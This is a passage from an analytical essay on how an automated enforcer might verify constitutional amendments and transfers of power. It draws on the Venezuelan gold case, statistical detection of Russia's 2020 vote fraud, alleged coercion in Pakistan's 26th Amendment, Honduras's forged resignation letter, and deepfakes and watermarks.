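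4. Members of Congress can object on only two grounds. Either the state did not lawfully certify the electors, or an elector's vote was not "regularly given", which The Dispatch explains could mean a vote for an ineligible candidate, on the wrong day or under improper influence. The law firm Wiley notes in *The Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022* that Congress will consider an objection only if a fifth of the members support it. Under the old law, one member of each house was enough.

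An enforcer using this method would have rejected the unofficial certificates of 2020 at the first step. In Oregon in 1876, it would have started with the wrong certificate, but Hayes could have asked the court to correct it. Counting only laws enacted before election day also stops a legislature from naming a friendlier certifier after seeing the result.

The security feature would have helped least, because it protects against outsiders who fake a certificate. None of these disputes was about a forged seal or signature, and most of the trouble came from insiders and officials who signed their own names.

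Two of the older cases would still be difficult under the Act. It is meant to settle disputes before the electors meet in mid-December, but Hawaii's court ruled eleven days after they had met, so a slow but honest recount could come too late. Louisiana's problem is more basic, because the Act assigns certification to an office and assumes that everyone knows who holds it. That would not help if two people claimed to be governor. So far the Act has governed only the January 2025 count, after an election whose loser accepted the result, so nobody knows how it would work in a serious dispute.

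### Two boards and one vault

The Venezuelan case is like Louisiana's, except that a foreign bank, rather than Congress, faced the rival claims. In January 2019 Juan Guaidó, the head of Venezuela's National Assembly, declared himself interim president, arguing that Nicolás Maduro's re-election had been illegitimate. Maduro kept control of the government. Both men appointed boards to the Central Bank of Venezuela, which kept gold at the Bank of England. The UK Supreme Court (2021) describes conflicting instructions about nearly US$1 billion of reserves in the Bank of England's vaults, and roughly US$120 million more that court-appointed receivers were holding for the central bank.

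To decide which board's instructions to follow, the Bank of England needed to know which claimant to the presidency had the power to appoint the board. Verifying every signature would not have settled this, because each board could show that the man it regarded as president had appointed it.

Guaidó's board won in the High Court and lost in the Court of Appeal. In *“Maduro Board” v “Guaidó Board”* (2021), the UK Supreme Court unanimously allowed the board's appeal in part. The court reasoned that Britain's constitution leaves the recognition of foreign governments and heads of state to the executive, so courts must accept the executive's statement about who is a head of state as conclusive. The rationale for this "one voice principle" is that some matters are peculiarly within the executive's knowledge. The British government had stated that it recognized Guaidó, so English courts had to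 treat him as president of Venezuela and could not treat Maduro as president for any purpose.

The judges decided whom the British government recognized as Venezuela's president, not who was president under Venezuela's constitution, which would have been far harder for them to establish. An enforcer that used this method would likewise replace a hard question about validity with an easier one about what a particular office has declared.

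Even the easier question took three courts to answer. The government had set out its position in a Foreign Office letter of 19 March 2020 and in public statements, but the parties disagreed about what these meant. The Court of Appeal thought they could mean that Britain recognized Guaidó as the lawful president while accepting that Maduro exercised the president's powers in fact. The UK Supreme Court listed the points in dispute, including in what capacity the government recognized either man, on what basis and from when. The designer of an attester's statement for a machine could turn that list into required fields for the office, its holder, its powers and the date from which the statement applies.

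Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal of Justice had ruled that Guaidó's appointments were invalid, and the UK Supreme Court left lower courts to decide whether to recognize those rulings. Deka Chambers' *Should the judgments of the Venezuelan Supreme Tribunal of Justice be recognised* (2023) explains why the Court of Appeal in 2023 refused to recognize them. The rulings rested on the Tribunal's view that Maduro was president, so accepting them would have contradicted the British government's recognition of Guaidó. The government's statement determined both which president English courts could accept and which Venezuelan rulings they could use, so an enforcer might wrongly count the recognized president and the national court as independent sources.

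Guaidó's interim presidency ended around the start of 2023, when his allies in the opposition voted to dissolve it, but the gold stayed where it was. US forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and Vice President Delcy Rodríguez became interim president. She has since tried several ways to recover the gold. *Venezuela Asks Britain for $1.95bn of Gold Buried Under London* (Lopez, 2026) reports that she wrote to King Charles in July, a few weeks after earthquakes killed more than 3,800 people. In August she said that her government was working with some members of the opposition to recover the gold, according to the state broadcaster's account, *President Delcy Rodríguez reiterates efforts to recover Venezuelan gold retained in England* (De La Cruz, 2026).

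On 28 October she publicly demanded the gold's return and said "Enough with the excuses", according to Jamaica Observer's *Venezuelan leader demands Bank of England return gold* (2026). She also told the foreign ministry and the attorney general to begin recovery procedures. Martinez (2026), in *Venezuela Gold Doubles in Value in London*, values the 31 tonnes at roughly US$4 billion. Maduro's removal did not by itself give her the authority that English courts had denied him. Under the 2021 ruling, any claim by her government in an English court would depend heavily on whether Britain recognizes her as president.

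### Freezing, following power and following recognition

In both cases the verifier needed a rule, fixed in advance, about whose decision would count, because closer inspection of the claimants' documents could not settle the choice between them. An attacker who knows the rule also knows whom to bribe, threaten or replace. In 1877 that person was the fifteenth commissioner, and under the 2022 Act it would be the certifying official, though the courts offer some protection. In the Venezuelan case it was the British foreign secretary, whose department could decide who controlled the gold by choosing whom to recognize. There are ways to avoid naming a decider, but each has drawbacks.

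An enforcer could freeze everything until the claimants settle their dispute. This suits gold, which doesn't deteriorate and in this case doubled in value while frozen. A settlement also remains possible, since a bank could safely release the gold if every plausible claimant signed the same instruction. But freezing gives each claimant a veto, and the people who own the gold go without it, in Venezuela's case for more than six years, including during a disaster. Congress did something similar in 1873, when it received two returns from Louisiana and counted neither, so the state had no say in the presidential election. Freezing is even less suitable for a term limit, because the enforcer has to apply either the old rule or the new one while it waits, and whoever benefits from that default has a reason to prolong the dispute.

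Following effective control means accepting whoever runs the ministries, courts and police. Control is easier to observe than legality and much harder to fake than a certificate. A bank that used this test would have dealt with Maduro's board throughout and then, presumably, with Rodríguez's government. It would have avoided years of litigation, but the test rewards anyone who takes power by force. A president who cancelled an election and kept the army's loyalty would pass it. The test also becomes circular if the enforcer is itself powerful. If the police robots obey whichever government the enforcer recognizes, that government will have effective control because the enforcer picked it, and the enforcer would be treating its own decision as evidence.

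Local officials cannot easily forge or coerce recognition by foreign governments, and a foreign ministry can answer quickly and in writing. But governments recognize one another partly for reasons of policy, and they often disagree. A drafter would therefore have to choose which governments to trust, which would give those governments power over the country's constitution. Recognition also provides too little detail to verify most amendments. Britain could declare who was president of Venezuela, but it would have no reason to know whether 70 members of a foreign parliament or only 61 had voted to repeal a term limit.

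For an amendment, the least bad choice is usually to name an office that decides, if the drafter also sets a deadline, a right of appeal and a way to establish who holds that office. Recognition by other governments or evidence of control could then serve as a warning that something is wrong, but would not be enough to change the constitution. Spreading the decision across several institutions can also help, but only to a point. The Electoral Commission drew its members from both houses of Congress and the Supreme Court, and replacing one justice was still enough to decide the presidency.

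## Russia in 2020 and Pakistan in 2024: votes without free consent

Nobody disputed who sat in Russia's parliament in 2020 or in Pakistan's in 2024, and both parliaments recorded the majorities they needed to amend the constitution. An enforcer that checked only who had voted and the totals would have accepted both results. In Russia, though, officials appear to have invented millions of votes in a national ballot on the amendments. In Pakistan, the totals were probably right, but several people alleged that lawmakers had voted under threat or after an abduction.

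### What the public vote added in Russia

Vladimir Putin's presidential term was due to end in 2024, and the constitution barred him from standing again. In January 2020 he proposed a package of amendments. In March the Duma, the lower house of parliament, added a clause that disregarded the terms he had already served, so that he could remain president until 2036.

Amendments of this kind need approval from two-thirds of the Duma, three-quarters of the upper house and the legislatures of two-thirds of the regions. The Duma voted 383 to 0, with 43 abstentions, and the upper house voted 160 to 1 (Socher 2020, *Farewell to the European Constitutional Tradition*). All 85 regional legislatures agreed within two days, and Putin signed the law on 14 March.

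Such a law normally takes effect on publication, but most of this one could take effect only after two approvals. The Constitutional Court first had to approve the amendments, which it did over a weekend. Then more than half of those voting in an "all-Russian vote" had to agree. Putin acknowledged that the law did not require a referendum, but he wanted a popular vote for legitimacy.

Belov describes the dispute over these extra steps in *2020 Constitutional Amendments in Russia*. Supporters saw them as additional guarantees. Opponents argued that nobody could add to the procedure in the constitution, so the amendments should have taken effect as soon as the ordinary steps were complete. An enforcer should have dropped the old term limit in March if the opponents were right, or in July if the government was. The Court's role was also circular, because it took its power to review amendments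 from the law it was reviewing, after ruling in 2014 that it had no such power.

Because the vote was not legally a referendum, the rules for referendums did not apply. Voters had to give a single answer on 206 amendments, which also promised to index pensions and defined marriage as the union of a man and a woman. Voting lasted from 25 June to 1 July, officially to reduce the risk of Covid-19. RFE/RL's *Election Monitors Find 'Unprecedented' Levels Of Fraud In Russian Vote* describes people voting in car boots, in parked buses and on tree stumps, with daily prize draws for those who took part. Almost 60 million people, four-fifths of the total, had voted before the main day, according to Riddle's *Where was the people's will in Russia's referendum*. The election commission invited no official international observers, as Fake Observers' *"All-Russian Voting" on amendments to the Constitution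 of the Russian Federation* notes. The official result was 77.92 per cent in favour, on a turnout of 68 per cent. (Some sources give 78.56 per cent, which leaves out spoiled ballots.)

### Turnout and the yes share

Russia publishes results for each polling station, and it had 96,765 stations in 2020. Sergey Shpilkin, a physicist who has studied Russian election data since the late 2000s, looks for signs of added ballots in these results. He assumes, as IStories puts it, that turnout "should not affect the ratio of votes cast for different candidates".

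Suppose a station has 1,000 registered voters and 400 of them vote, 260 yes and 140 no, so the yes share is 65 per cent. Officials then add 300 yes ballots. Turnout rises to 70 per cent and the yes share to 80 per cent (560 out of 700), while the number of no votes stays at 140. If this happens at many stations, the ones with the highest turnout will also have the highest yes share.

The same arithmetic gives an estimate of the fraud. Untouched stations have 13 yes votes for every 7 no votes, so the station should have 260 yes votes to match its 140 no votes. It reported 560, an excess of 300.

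Polling stations in the 2020 data fell into two groups. *Suspect peaks in Russia's "referendum" results* (Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov, 2020) places one group at about 43 per cent turnout and 65 per cent yes, and the other at 70 per cent turnout or more and 75 per cent yes or more. The official national result fell between them, where there were few stations. From the low-turnout group, Shpilkin estimated that true turnout was about 45 per cent and the true yes share about 65 per cent. RFE/RL reports that he estimated 22.4 million of the 57.7 million recorded yes votes were anomalous.

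Such a pattern could arise without fraud if people in villages were both keener on Putin and more likely to vote than people in cities. Meduza's *Here's why statisticians are calling Putin's constitutional plebiscite the most fraudulent vote* (2020) accepts that Shpilkin's model could count real differences between places as fraud. The model can also miss fraud, because in parts of the Caucasus almost every station reports near-total turnout and support, which leaves no honest results to compare with.

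Local results make the innocent explanation harder to believe, because no difference between town and country would produce these patterns. In the town of Klintsy, odd-numbered polling stations all reported a turnout of 90.0 per cent and even-numbered ones 91.0 per cent. In Nalchik, most stations reported a yes vote of about 90 per cent, but a few, scattered at random, reported about 40 per cent with the same turnout.

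The figure of 22.4 million is less certain than the existence of fraud. It rests on the assumption that officials only added ballots, which Shpilkin, in *The State Duma elections*, concedes is "not fully accurate". If officials at the example station had changed 50 no votes to yes, the same calculation would give an excess of about 143. Neretin (2012), in *On statistical researches of parliament elections in the Russian Federation, 04.12.2011*, was much stricter about similar work on the 2011 election. He thought statistics proved falsification of about 1 per cent and that stronger claims were mathematically unsound.

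### Too many round percentages

A different test looks for made-up numbers. Russian stations report how many ballots they counted, not percentages, so an official who wants 85 per cent in favour from 1,020 ballots must multiply 1,020 by 0.85 and report 867. One such result isn't suspicious, since 866 would give 84.9 per cent and 868 would give 85.1. But if many officials do this, too many stations will have results of exactly 85.0 per cent.

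Some honest stations will also report a whole percentage by chance. If "whole" means within 0.05 of a whole number, the chance is about one in ten for turnout and the same for the yes share. The chance that at least one of them is whole is 1 − 0.9², or about 19 per cent. Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2014), in *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints*, refined this estimate by simulation. They took each station's reported turnout and result as the true chance that a voter there would turn out or choose the winner, then simulated the election 10,000 times and counted the whole percentages.

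The elections of 2000 and 2003 had about as many such stations as the simulations predicted. From 2004 onwards the excess was around 1,000 stations, and it reached almost 2,000 in 2008. In 2020 it was 3,670, the highest for any federal vote under Putin. The spikes appeared only in the suspicious group of stations, above roughly 70 per cent turnout and 75 per cent yes.

Using the elections from 2000 to 2012, Kobak and colleagues checked several innocent explanations.

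- Small numbers easily produce whole percentages. At a station with 100 voters, every possible turnout is a whole percentage. The researchers left out stations with fewer than 100 voters, and any remaining effect would have appeared in the simulations too.
- Tired officials might round their counts. But a round count seldom gives a round percentage, and leaving out stations with round counts reduced the excess only slightly.
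- Families and friends may vote alike. Simulated voters who acted in groups of up to ten produced no excess.
- Whole percentages might be common in any election. The researchers found no excess in Spain, Germany or Poland, and in Russia they found none at half percentages such as 70.5.

Most of the excess came from 15 regions. Without them, the link between turnout and the winner's share also became much weaker, so two tests with different assumptions identified the same regions. But the round-percentage test can't measure how much fraud occurred, because a dishonest official may choose a figure that isn't round, such as 84.7 per cent, and a station with a falsified result may still contain many real votes.

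An enforcer could run both tests within minutes of publication. But officials who know about the tests can invent numbers that are less obviously fake, or withhold station results, as Venezuela's did in 2024. Russia still published its results that year, but Shukshin (2024), writing for the election monitor Golos, had to get past captchas, encryption and blocking to download them.

### Ballots in a suspicious order

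The order in which officials read out ballots can also reveal fraud. If half the voters at a station support a candidate, the chance that 20 ballots in a row will all be for that candidate is about one in a million. *Dual approach to proving electoral fraud via statistics and forensics* (Podlazov and Makarov, 2024) applies this idea to a council election in Vlasikha, a garrison town near Moscow. At one station, three packs of identical ballots for five pro-government candidates interrupted the votes for the opposition. The packs held 129 ballots in total, the same number as the sealed bag from the first day of voting.

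Physical evidence supported the statistics. Officials had locked each day's ballots in a numbered security bag, and each bag's number matched the public log when they opened it. But photographs showed that at seven of the nine stations someone had replaced the sealing tape or the whole bag overnight. The factory had apparently made bags in pairs with the same number. The statistical and physical evidence agreed at eight of the nine stations, and at the ninth the physical evidence was inconclusive. A machine that only compared bag numbers with the log would have passed every station.

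Even this test was easy to defeat, because stirring the ballots before counting broke up the packs. The evidence also didn't change the result. Officials certified the election at once, police and courts rejected the complaints, and police later destroyed bags they had seized "as garbage". The electronic polling stations left almost nothing to examine.

### Would yes have won anyway?

Shpilkin's corrected yes share of 65 per cent still exceeds the low legal threshold for the 2020 vote. *Building voting coalitions in electoral authoritarian regimes* (Chaisty and Whitefield, 2023) reports a telephone survey of 1,200 Russians in the weeks after the vote. Of the respondents who had voted, 44 per cent opposed the amendments, twice the official share. Only 17 per cent of the electorate gave keeping Putin in power as their main reason for supporting the package, and promises on pensions and wages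 attracted many of the others. The survey suggests a real but much smaller majority, won partly by tying the term limit to popular measures.

A referendum on a new Russian constitution is valid only if more than half of the electorate takes part. The corrected turnout of 45 per cent would have fallen short, but the special rules for the all-Russian vote did not include this requirement.

An enforcer would be unwise to conclude from this that the amendments passed despite the badly wrong record. The 65 per cent is a model's estimate, so the enforcer would be replacing the count with a guess. It would also be assuming that people who invented 20 million votes had otherwise run a fair campaign. Golos considered a free expression of the people's will impossible under the organizers' rules, and Shukshin refused to call his own corrected figures for the 2024 presidential election honest, because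 opponents had been murdered and excluded. When anomalies are strong, the enforcer would do better to require a new vote under the ordinary referendum rules. There was time for one in 2020, since Putin's term had almost four years left.

### Pakistan: two votes that settled the matter

Pakistan's Twenty-sixth Amendment, passed overnight on 20–21 October 2024, gave politicians more influence over the appointment of senior judges. An amendment needs two-thirds of each house, which in the Senate meant 64 of 96 members. The News' *Parliament gains the upper hand over judiciary through 26th Constitutional Amendment* (2024) reports a Senate vote of 65 to 4. Dawn's *26th Constitutional Amendment awaits presidential assent after sailing through NA* (2024) reports that the National Assembly passed it at about 5am with 225 votes, one more than it needed.

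The government won some of these votes by ordinary bargaining. Nukta's *26 meetings shape fate of Pakistan's 26th constitutional amendment* (2024) describes how it withdrew its first draft and made concessions to JUI-F, a religious party whose 13 votes in the two houses it needed. The Truth International reports that this left the government confident of 63 senators, one fewer than it needed.

The missing votes came from Naseema Ehsan and Qasim Roonjho, two senators from the Balochistan National Party (BNP), whose leader, Akhtar Mengal, opposed the amendment. Four days before the vote, Mengal said that Ehsan's son had been "abducted" and that she was confined to her apartment. When both senators arrived at parliament, Ehsan told reporters she would not have been there if she had been abducted, according to Aaj English TV. Roonjho looked weak and needed a wheelchair.

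The following Tuesday, Roonjho alleged he had been abducted and forced to vote for the amendment. Within hours he retracted the claim and said he had made it under pressure, as The Standard's *BNP-Mengal Senator First Alleges, then Retracts 'Abduction' Allegation* reports. Mengal told both senators to resign and accused the ruling coalition of coercion.

There were similar complaints involving Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), the party of the jailed former prime minister Imran Khan. Nukta reports that the government brought PTI-backed members to the National Assembly under heavy security, kept them out of public view and seated them on its own benches. A year later, a PTI senator said that ten family members had been abducted during the passage of the 2024 amendment, according to Dawn's *Govt manoeuvres 27th Amendment passage through Senate*.

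The government defended the amendment on its merits. Tripathi and Kumar's *The Story of the 26th Amendment* reports that the prime minister called it a historic day for democracy and that supporters described it as an overdue assertion of parliament's supremacy over the judges. These arguments do not address the allegations of coercion, because even a good amendment can be passed by coercion. Ehsan's denial does address them, but only in her own case, and it is weak evidence if her son was in danger when she made it.

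These allegations mattered because the margin was tight. When an amendment needs *t* votes and passes with *v*, coercion changed the result if at least *v* − *t* + 1 people voted for it only because they were coerced.

| Vote | Needed | Recorded | Coerced votes that would be decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, Twenty-sixth Amendment, Senate | 64 | 65 | 2 |
| Pakistan, Twenty-sixth Amendment, National Assembly | 224 | 225 | 2 |
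| Pakistan, Twenty-seventh Amendment, National Assembly | 224 | 234 | 11 |
| Russia, 2020 amendments, Duma | 300 | 383 | 84 |

A supermajority rule makes amendments harder to pass, but it also leaves governments a few votes short more often, and a government in that position may need to threaten only two people. A wide margin doesn't prove that legislators voted freely either. No member of the Duma voted against the amendments, but that result reflects who could get elected to the Duma more than it reflects consent to the amendments.

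### The court that would hear the challenge

A court could summon witnesses and decide whether the two senators had acted freely, but the amendment changed the courts. *26th Constitutional amendment is a blow to the independence of the judiciary* (2024), from the International Commission of Jurists (ICJ), explains that a commission on which judges had become a minority would choose special "constitutional benches". Only these benches could interpret the constitution, and pending constitutional cases moved to them. A petition against the amendment would therefore go to judges selected under it. The ICJ also objects that the government kept the drafts secret and that both houses passed the bill in less than 24 hours.

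The Twenty-seventh Amendment went further in November 2025 by creating a Federal Constitutional Court. The new court hears cases on how to interpret the constitution (Ahmad and Asghar, 2025), and the Supreme Court became an appeal court for other matters (The Standard, *27th Amendment is Attack on Independence of Judiciary*). Amnesty International's *Pakistan's Twenty-seventh Constitutional Amendment Attacks the Independence of the Judiciary* (2026) concludes that the new court lacks independence and that the amendment weakens judges' security of tenure. The government called the amendment historic and said the idea of a constitutional court came from a charter its two main parties signed in 2006.

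The National Assembly approved this amendment by 234 votes to 4 while the opposition walked out, according to Arab News' *Pakistan's lower house passes 27th constitutional amendment*. FAFEN, a Pakistani election-monitoring network, counted 296 members present, the highest attendance of the session, in its *Session Briefer* (2025). An automated enforcer that treated high attendance as a sign of healthy debate would have rated that sitting the best of the session.

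If the new court upheld the Twenty-sixth Amendment, an enforcer shouldn't count the ruling as independent confirmation. A drafter could reduce the problem by sending any challenge to the judges who had jurisdiction before the disputed amendment, and by keeping them in office until they rule. Those judges would have their own interest in the outcome, because the amendment cut their powers, but at least the government would not have chosen them for the case.

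### What can be detected

Fabricated votes leave statistical traces because people are bad at imitating the results of thousands of independent decisions, but a coerced vote is actually cast. If Roonjho voted under threat, the Senate's count of 65 votes was still accurate, and no analysis of that count would reveal the threat. There is also no large sample to study, because the question concerns one person's vote on one night.

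Shpilkin's first test cannot distinguish mass coercion from ballot stuffing. If a factory manager had ordered 300 employees to vote yes at the station where officials added 300 yes ballots, and the officials had added none, turnout would still be 70 per cent and the yes share 80 per cent. Checking for round percentages would help, because frightened employees do not arrive in the exact numbers needed for 85.0 per cent. An enforcer that found a strong link between turnout and support but no excess of round percentages would have some reason to suspect pressure on voters, though the link could equally reflect an honest difference between places.

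Evidence of coercion has to come mainly from people, whose accounts may change with the pressure on them. Roonjho gave two opposite accounts in a day, and someone still in danger may falsely claim or falsely deny coercion. A later statement from a safe place would be more reliable, but it might come years after the amendment had taken effect. Reporters can help by finding relatives, drivers and hospital records, but only if they can publish what they find.

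An enforcer also could not let every allegation of coercion block an amendment. If a lawful amendment passed with one vote to spare, two members of the majority who changed their minds could undo it by claiming that someone had threatened them. The other warning signs in Pakistan, such as secret drafts, a vote before dawn and members arriving under guard, are easier to observe, but honest governments sometimes legislate overnight and protect members who have received threats. Together these signs could justify a delay and an inquiry, but not a finding of coercion.

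### Secret ballots, observers and repeated votes

A secret ballot prevents a coercer from checking whether a threatened person obeyed. It protects the public better than it protects members of a parliament, because so few members' votes are in doubt. Suppose Pakistan's government had 63 reliable senators and had threatened two more. Even in a secret vote, the government could tell from a total of 65 that both had complied, or from a total of 63 that both had refused. If the total were 64, the government would know that one had refused but not which one, and it could punish both.

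Secrecy also makes a false count harder to expose. If parliament votes by name, a clerk who reports 61 votes as 70 has to list nine members who did not vote that way, and any of them can object. After a secret ballot, no member can show how they voted. Named votes are probably better for amendments in parliament, with protection for members and their families.

In a national vote, a regime can get around the secret ballot by adding ballots or by moving the voting out of the booth. For example, a manager can watch an employee vote online at their desk. In Moscow, 1.09 million people, one voter in seven, registered to vote online in 2020, according to Meduza's *It looks like a scam* (2020).

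Observers can make it harder to add ballots. In the 2011 Duma election, researchers sent volunteers to 156 randomly chosen polling stations out of 3,164 in Moscow. They kept the choice secret until the last moment so officials could not prepare, according to Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow* (2013). By comparing the observed stations with the rest, the researchers estimated that the ruling party's true vote share was at least 11 percentage points lower than the official one, as Caltech's election blog reports. This was strong evidence because random assignment should have made the two groups similar in wealth and political taste.

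*Election observer effects* (Buzin, Brondum and Robertson, 2016) reports a different result from a second experiment in the same election, which assigned 768 observers at random in 21 Russian cities and found only small effects on turnout and the ruling party's vote. Fraud may have been rarer in those cities, or officials may have committed it where observers could not see it. Officials in Vlasikha had found a way to do this by 2024. Observers and candidates watched almost continuously during the day, and someone swapped the ballots at night. A week of voting at makeshift stations gives observers many more hours and places to cover. A government can also get rid of the observers, and Golos, Russia's best-known monitoring group, had shut down by July 2025. Audits of paper ballots can check a count more directly, but they cannot detect a threat or a ballot swapped before the count.

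Sweden, like the country in the opening example, requires a second vote in parliament after a general election. That rule would have made the alleged coercion in Pakistan much harder. The government would have had to keep up the threats for months, or repeat them against whoever held the seats after the election. Roonjho would have had time to reach safety and settle on one account, and voters could have removed members who had changed sides. The delay would also have given judges time to hear a challenge before the amendment changed the courts.

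The rule's weak point is the election between the two votes. Shpilkin estimated that Russia's ruling party won 31 to 33 per cent of the party-list vote in the 2021 Duma election, while officials reported nearly 50. The party kept its two-thirds majority, so under the Swedish rule it could have passed the 2020 amendments again in 2021. A government can also call the election early, before witnesses have come forward, or frighten the new members as it did the old ones. A fixed minimum gap would deal with early elections, but it would not help if the government controlled the count. The double vote therefore works best against a government that can put pressure on a few legislators but cannot yet rig a national election.

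## Honduras's resignation letter and fabricated video: forged evidence of official acts

On 28 June 2009, the Honduran Congress heard a resignation letter attributed to President Manuel Zelaya and replaced him the same day. Zelaya said he had never signed it. Investigators later found that the letter was false, whereas Pakistan's senators did cast the votes recorded in their names. No member of Congress had asked for a check, although a phone call might have been enough. AI tools have since made it cheap to fabricate a president's face and voice as well.

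### The letter from President Zelaya

Zelaya had planned an opinion poll for that day on calling an assembly to rewrite the constitution. The courts had ruled against the poll, and critics said he wanted to remove the ban on re-election. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Honduras* describes how soldiers stormed his residence at 5am and flew him to Costa Rica in his pyjamas. A power cut of at least five hours stopped radio and television stations from reporting the coup.

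Later that day the secretary of Congress, José Alfredo Saavedra, read out the letter. 6abc, a US television station, reported that the letter was dated Thursday 25 June and gave "the polarized political situation" and "insuperable health problems" as the reasons for resigning. A majority accepted it by a show of hands. Congress then adopted a decree that removed Zelaya and made its own president, Roberto Micheletti, president of the country.

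A truth commission later found that no member of Congress had asked to verify where the letter came from or whether it was authentic, according to the Honduran news site Revistazo. This finding is more credible because the commission also held Zelaya partly responsible for his own expulsion.

Members could have made several checks without any forensic equipment.

- **The date.** On 25 June, the day he supposedly resigned, Zelaya's government published a decree ordering the poll. The next day he publicly refused to obey the Supreme Court. He was still behaving like a president.
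- **The letter's route.** Saavedra could have said who gave him the letter, when, and who had held it for three days. Members could also have asked to see the original.
- **The health problems.** A doctor could have confirmed them.
- **Zelaya himself.** He was giving telephone interviews from the airport in San José that day.

The decree should also have raised suspicion. In a July 2009 cable, which appears in Latin America Bureau's *WikiLeaks involve Honduras*, the US embassy pointed out that the decree did not mention the letter. The decree removed Zelaya for his conduct, which the embassy thought Congress had no power to do. If he had already resigned, Congress would have had no president to remove. An enforcer that read only the letter would have recorded a resignation. Comparing the letter with the decree would have shown that they gave different reasons for the same vacancy.

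The record of the vote was also unreliable. Some defenders of the coup called the vote unanimous, and others gave a result of 123 to 5. The cable reports that there was no recorded vote, and a source in the congressional leadership told the embassy that too few members were present for a valid one. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights notes that the new authorities never mentioned the letter again.

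Even a genuine signature would not have proved that Zelaya resigned voluntarily, because soldiers could have made him sign at gunpoint. Micheletti, who led the Congress that accepted the letter, also gained from it, since the vice president had resigned and he was next in line for the presidency. In the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report No. 382/21* (2021), Zelaya and his fellow petitioners say that the courts later rejected eight claims against the decree because the claimants had no direct personal interest.

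Some of the coup's supporters then cited Article 239 of the constitution, under which an official who proposes changing the ban on re-election immediately loses office. An automated enforcer might apply such a clause literally, but the article does not specify who decides whether someone has broken it. The embassy knew of no occasion when Zelaya had publicly proposed re-election. It added that the same reasoning would have forced out Micheletti, who had considered legislation for a vote on a constituent assembly.

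### Fabricated coups and announcements

In March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers posted a deepfake, a video that uses AI to fabricate a person's words or actions, on a Ukrainian television channel's website. It showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender. The head sat oddly on the body, and Zelensky denied it the same day in a video of his own. His government had warned the public two weeks earlier to expect such a fake.

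Later fabrications needed less skill. In December 2025 a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso posted an AI-made news report about a colonel seizing power in France. It drew more than 12 million views, according to Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French 'coup' video has no regrets* (2025), and earned him seven euros. Nichol's *African leader fooled by fake report of French 'coup'* puts the total at over 16 million and reports that a worried African president messaged Emmanuel Macron to ask what was happening. Macron's officials asked Facebook to remove the video, but it refused, even after Macron himself called.

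False reports can use real footage, which even a perfect deepfake detector would not flag. In May 2025 social media carried false stories of a coup in Ivory Coast, some of them AI-generated. But one TikTok clip with more than 800,000 views used real gunfire from the tensions between India and Pakistan, according to the BBC's *Why 'pan-Africanist' influencers pushed rumours of a coup* (2025).

The Ivorian coup story was easier to disprove because it included details that could be checked. One influencer claimed that the new government had shut down the internet. DAIDAC's *Inside the Coup that Never Happened* checked this with NetBlocks, an independent monitor of internet connections, and found no sign of a shutdown. RoundCheck (2025) reported that the presidency's X account also showed President Ouattara chairing a meeting of ministers on 21 May. The NetBlocks data was stronger evidence than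 the X account, because people who had seized the presidency could have seized its account as well.

Forgers have continued to fake official announcements in 2026. In June, Nigeria's Defence Headquarters disowned a video of its most senior officer, according to allAfrica's *DHQ Debunks Viral Video Falsely Portraying Military Chiefs* (2026). In August, deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers calling for surrender gathered about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to research by the misinformation tracker NewsGuard, reported in gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026).

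### Fake pictures of a real capture

The US did capture Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, but the first pictures of the capture to spread were fakes. President Trump announced it that morning but didn't release a photograph until hours later, and in the meantime a picture of Maduro between two US drug enforcement agents went viral. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026) found signs that someone had made or altered that picture with Google's AI software. *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos* (Dirga, 2026) reports that one creator of fake images boasted of 7.6 million views on Facebook, and traces a picture of Maduro in handcuffs to a photograph of a Ukrainian politician arrested in 2022.

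An enforcer that examined these pictures might correctly reject every one and then wrongly conclude that Maduro was still in power. Some chatbots did deny the capture, though for a different reason. A fake picture, like a forged certificate, does not disprove the event, because people also make fakes of real events, often just to get views. Someone who wanted to hide a genuine amendment could circulate bad forgeries of its certificate so that the real one looked like another forgery.

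The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for a related effect, in which a liar can dismiss genuine evidence as fake once people know that convincing fakes exist. People may also doubt a genuine video when the person in it wants them to believe it. On 11 March 2026, during the war with Iran, a video on X appeared to show the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, lying injured on rubble. The fact-checking site PolitiFact found signs of AI, including a worker who vanished. The next day Netanyahu gave a real press briefing, but people claimed that a screenshot showed six fingers on one of his hands, and concluded that the video was AI-generated and that he was dead. Chopra (2026) reports in *What's real anymore?* that one such post gained nearly five million views.

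Tuquero (2026), in *No, Netanyahu didn't have six fingers during his press conference*, counted five fingers on each hand and noted that several news outlets had reported on the briefing. Netanyahu then posted a video of himself drinking coffee and holding up his hand. Gujarat Samachar's *'AI-generated' Netanyahu video fuels fresh internet speculation* reports that the chatbot Grok labeled this video a deepfake. Chowdhury (2026), in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, writes that three videos failed to end the argument, partly because of faulty AI tools and misapplied forensic techniques. If a constitution transferred power on a leader's death, an enforcer that judged a video's authenticity by how many fingers it appeared to show could have removed a prime minister who was still alive.

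### Detectors and watermarks

AI detectors look for traces that generators leave in a file, such as unnatural textures or lip movements that do not match the sound. They often do well on laboratory test sets but much worse on material from the internet. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on video, audio and images that people had circulated in 2024. The best commercial products correctly classified about 78 per cent of the videos, 82 per cent of the images and 89 per cent of the audio, and open-source detectors did worse.

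Average accuracy also overstates how well a detector works against a determined forger. Suppose the detector catches 90 per cent of fakes and the forger makes ten versions of one fake announcement. If the detector's errors are independent, the chance that at least one version gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A forger with a copy of the detector can test versions in private and send only one that passes.

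A watermark is a more reliable sign. Google's SynthID puts an invisible pattern into the output of Google's AI tools, and a detector checks for it. The detector identified several of the Maduro fakes with very high confidence. It found the watermark in only small areas of the picture with the two agents, probably because someone had added grain and a date stamp. The most widely shared copy looked like a photograph of a television screen, which makes detection even harder.

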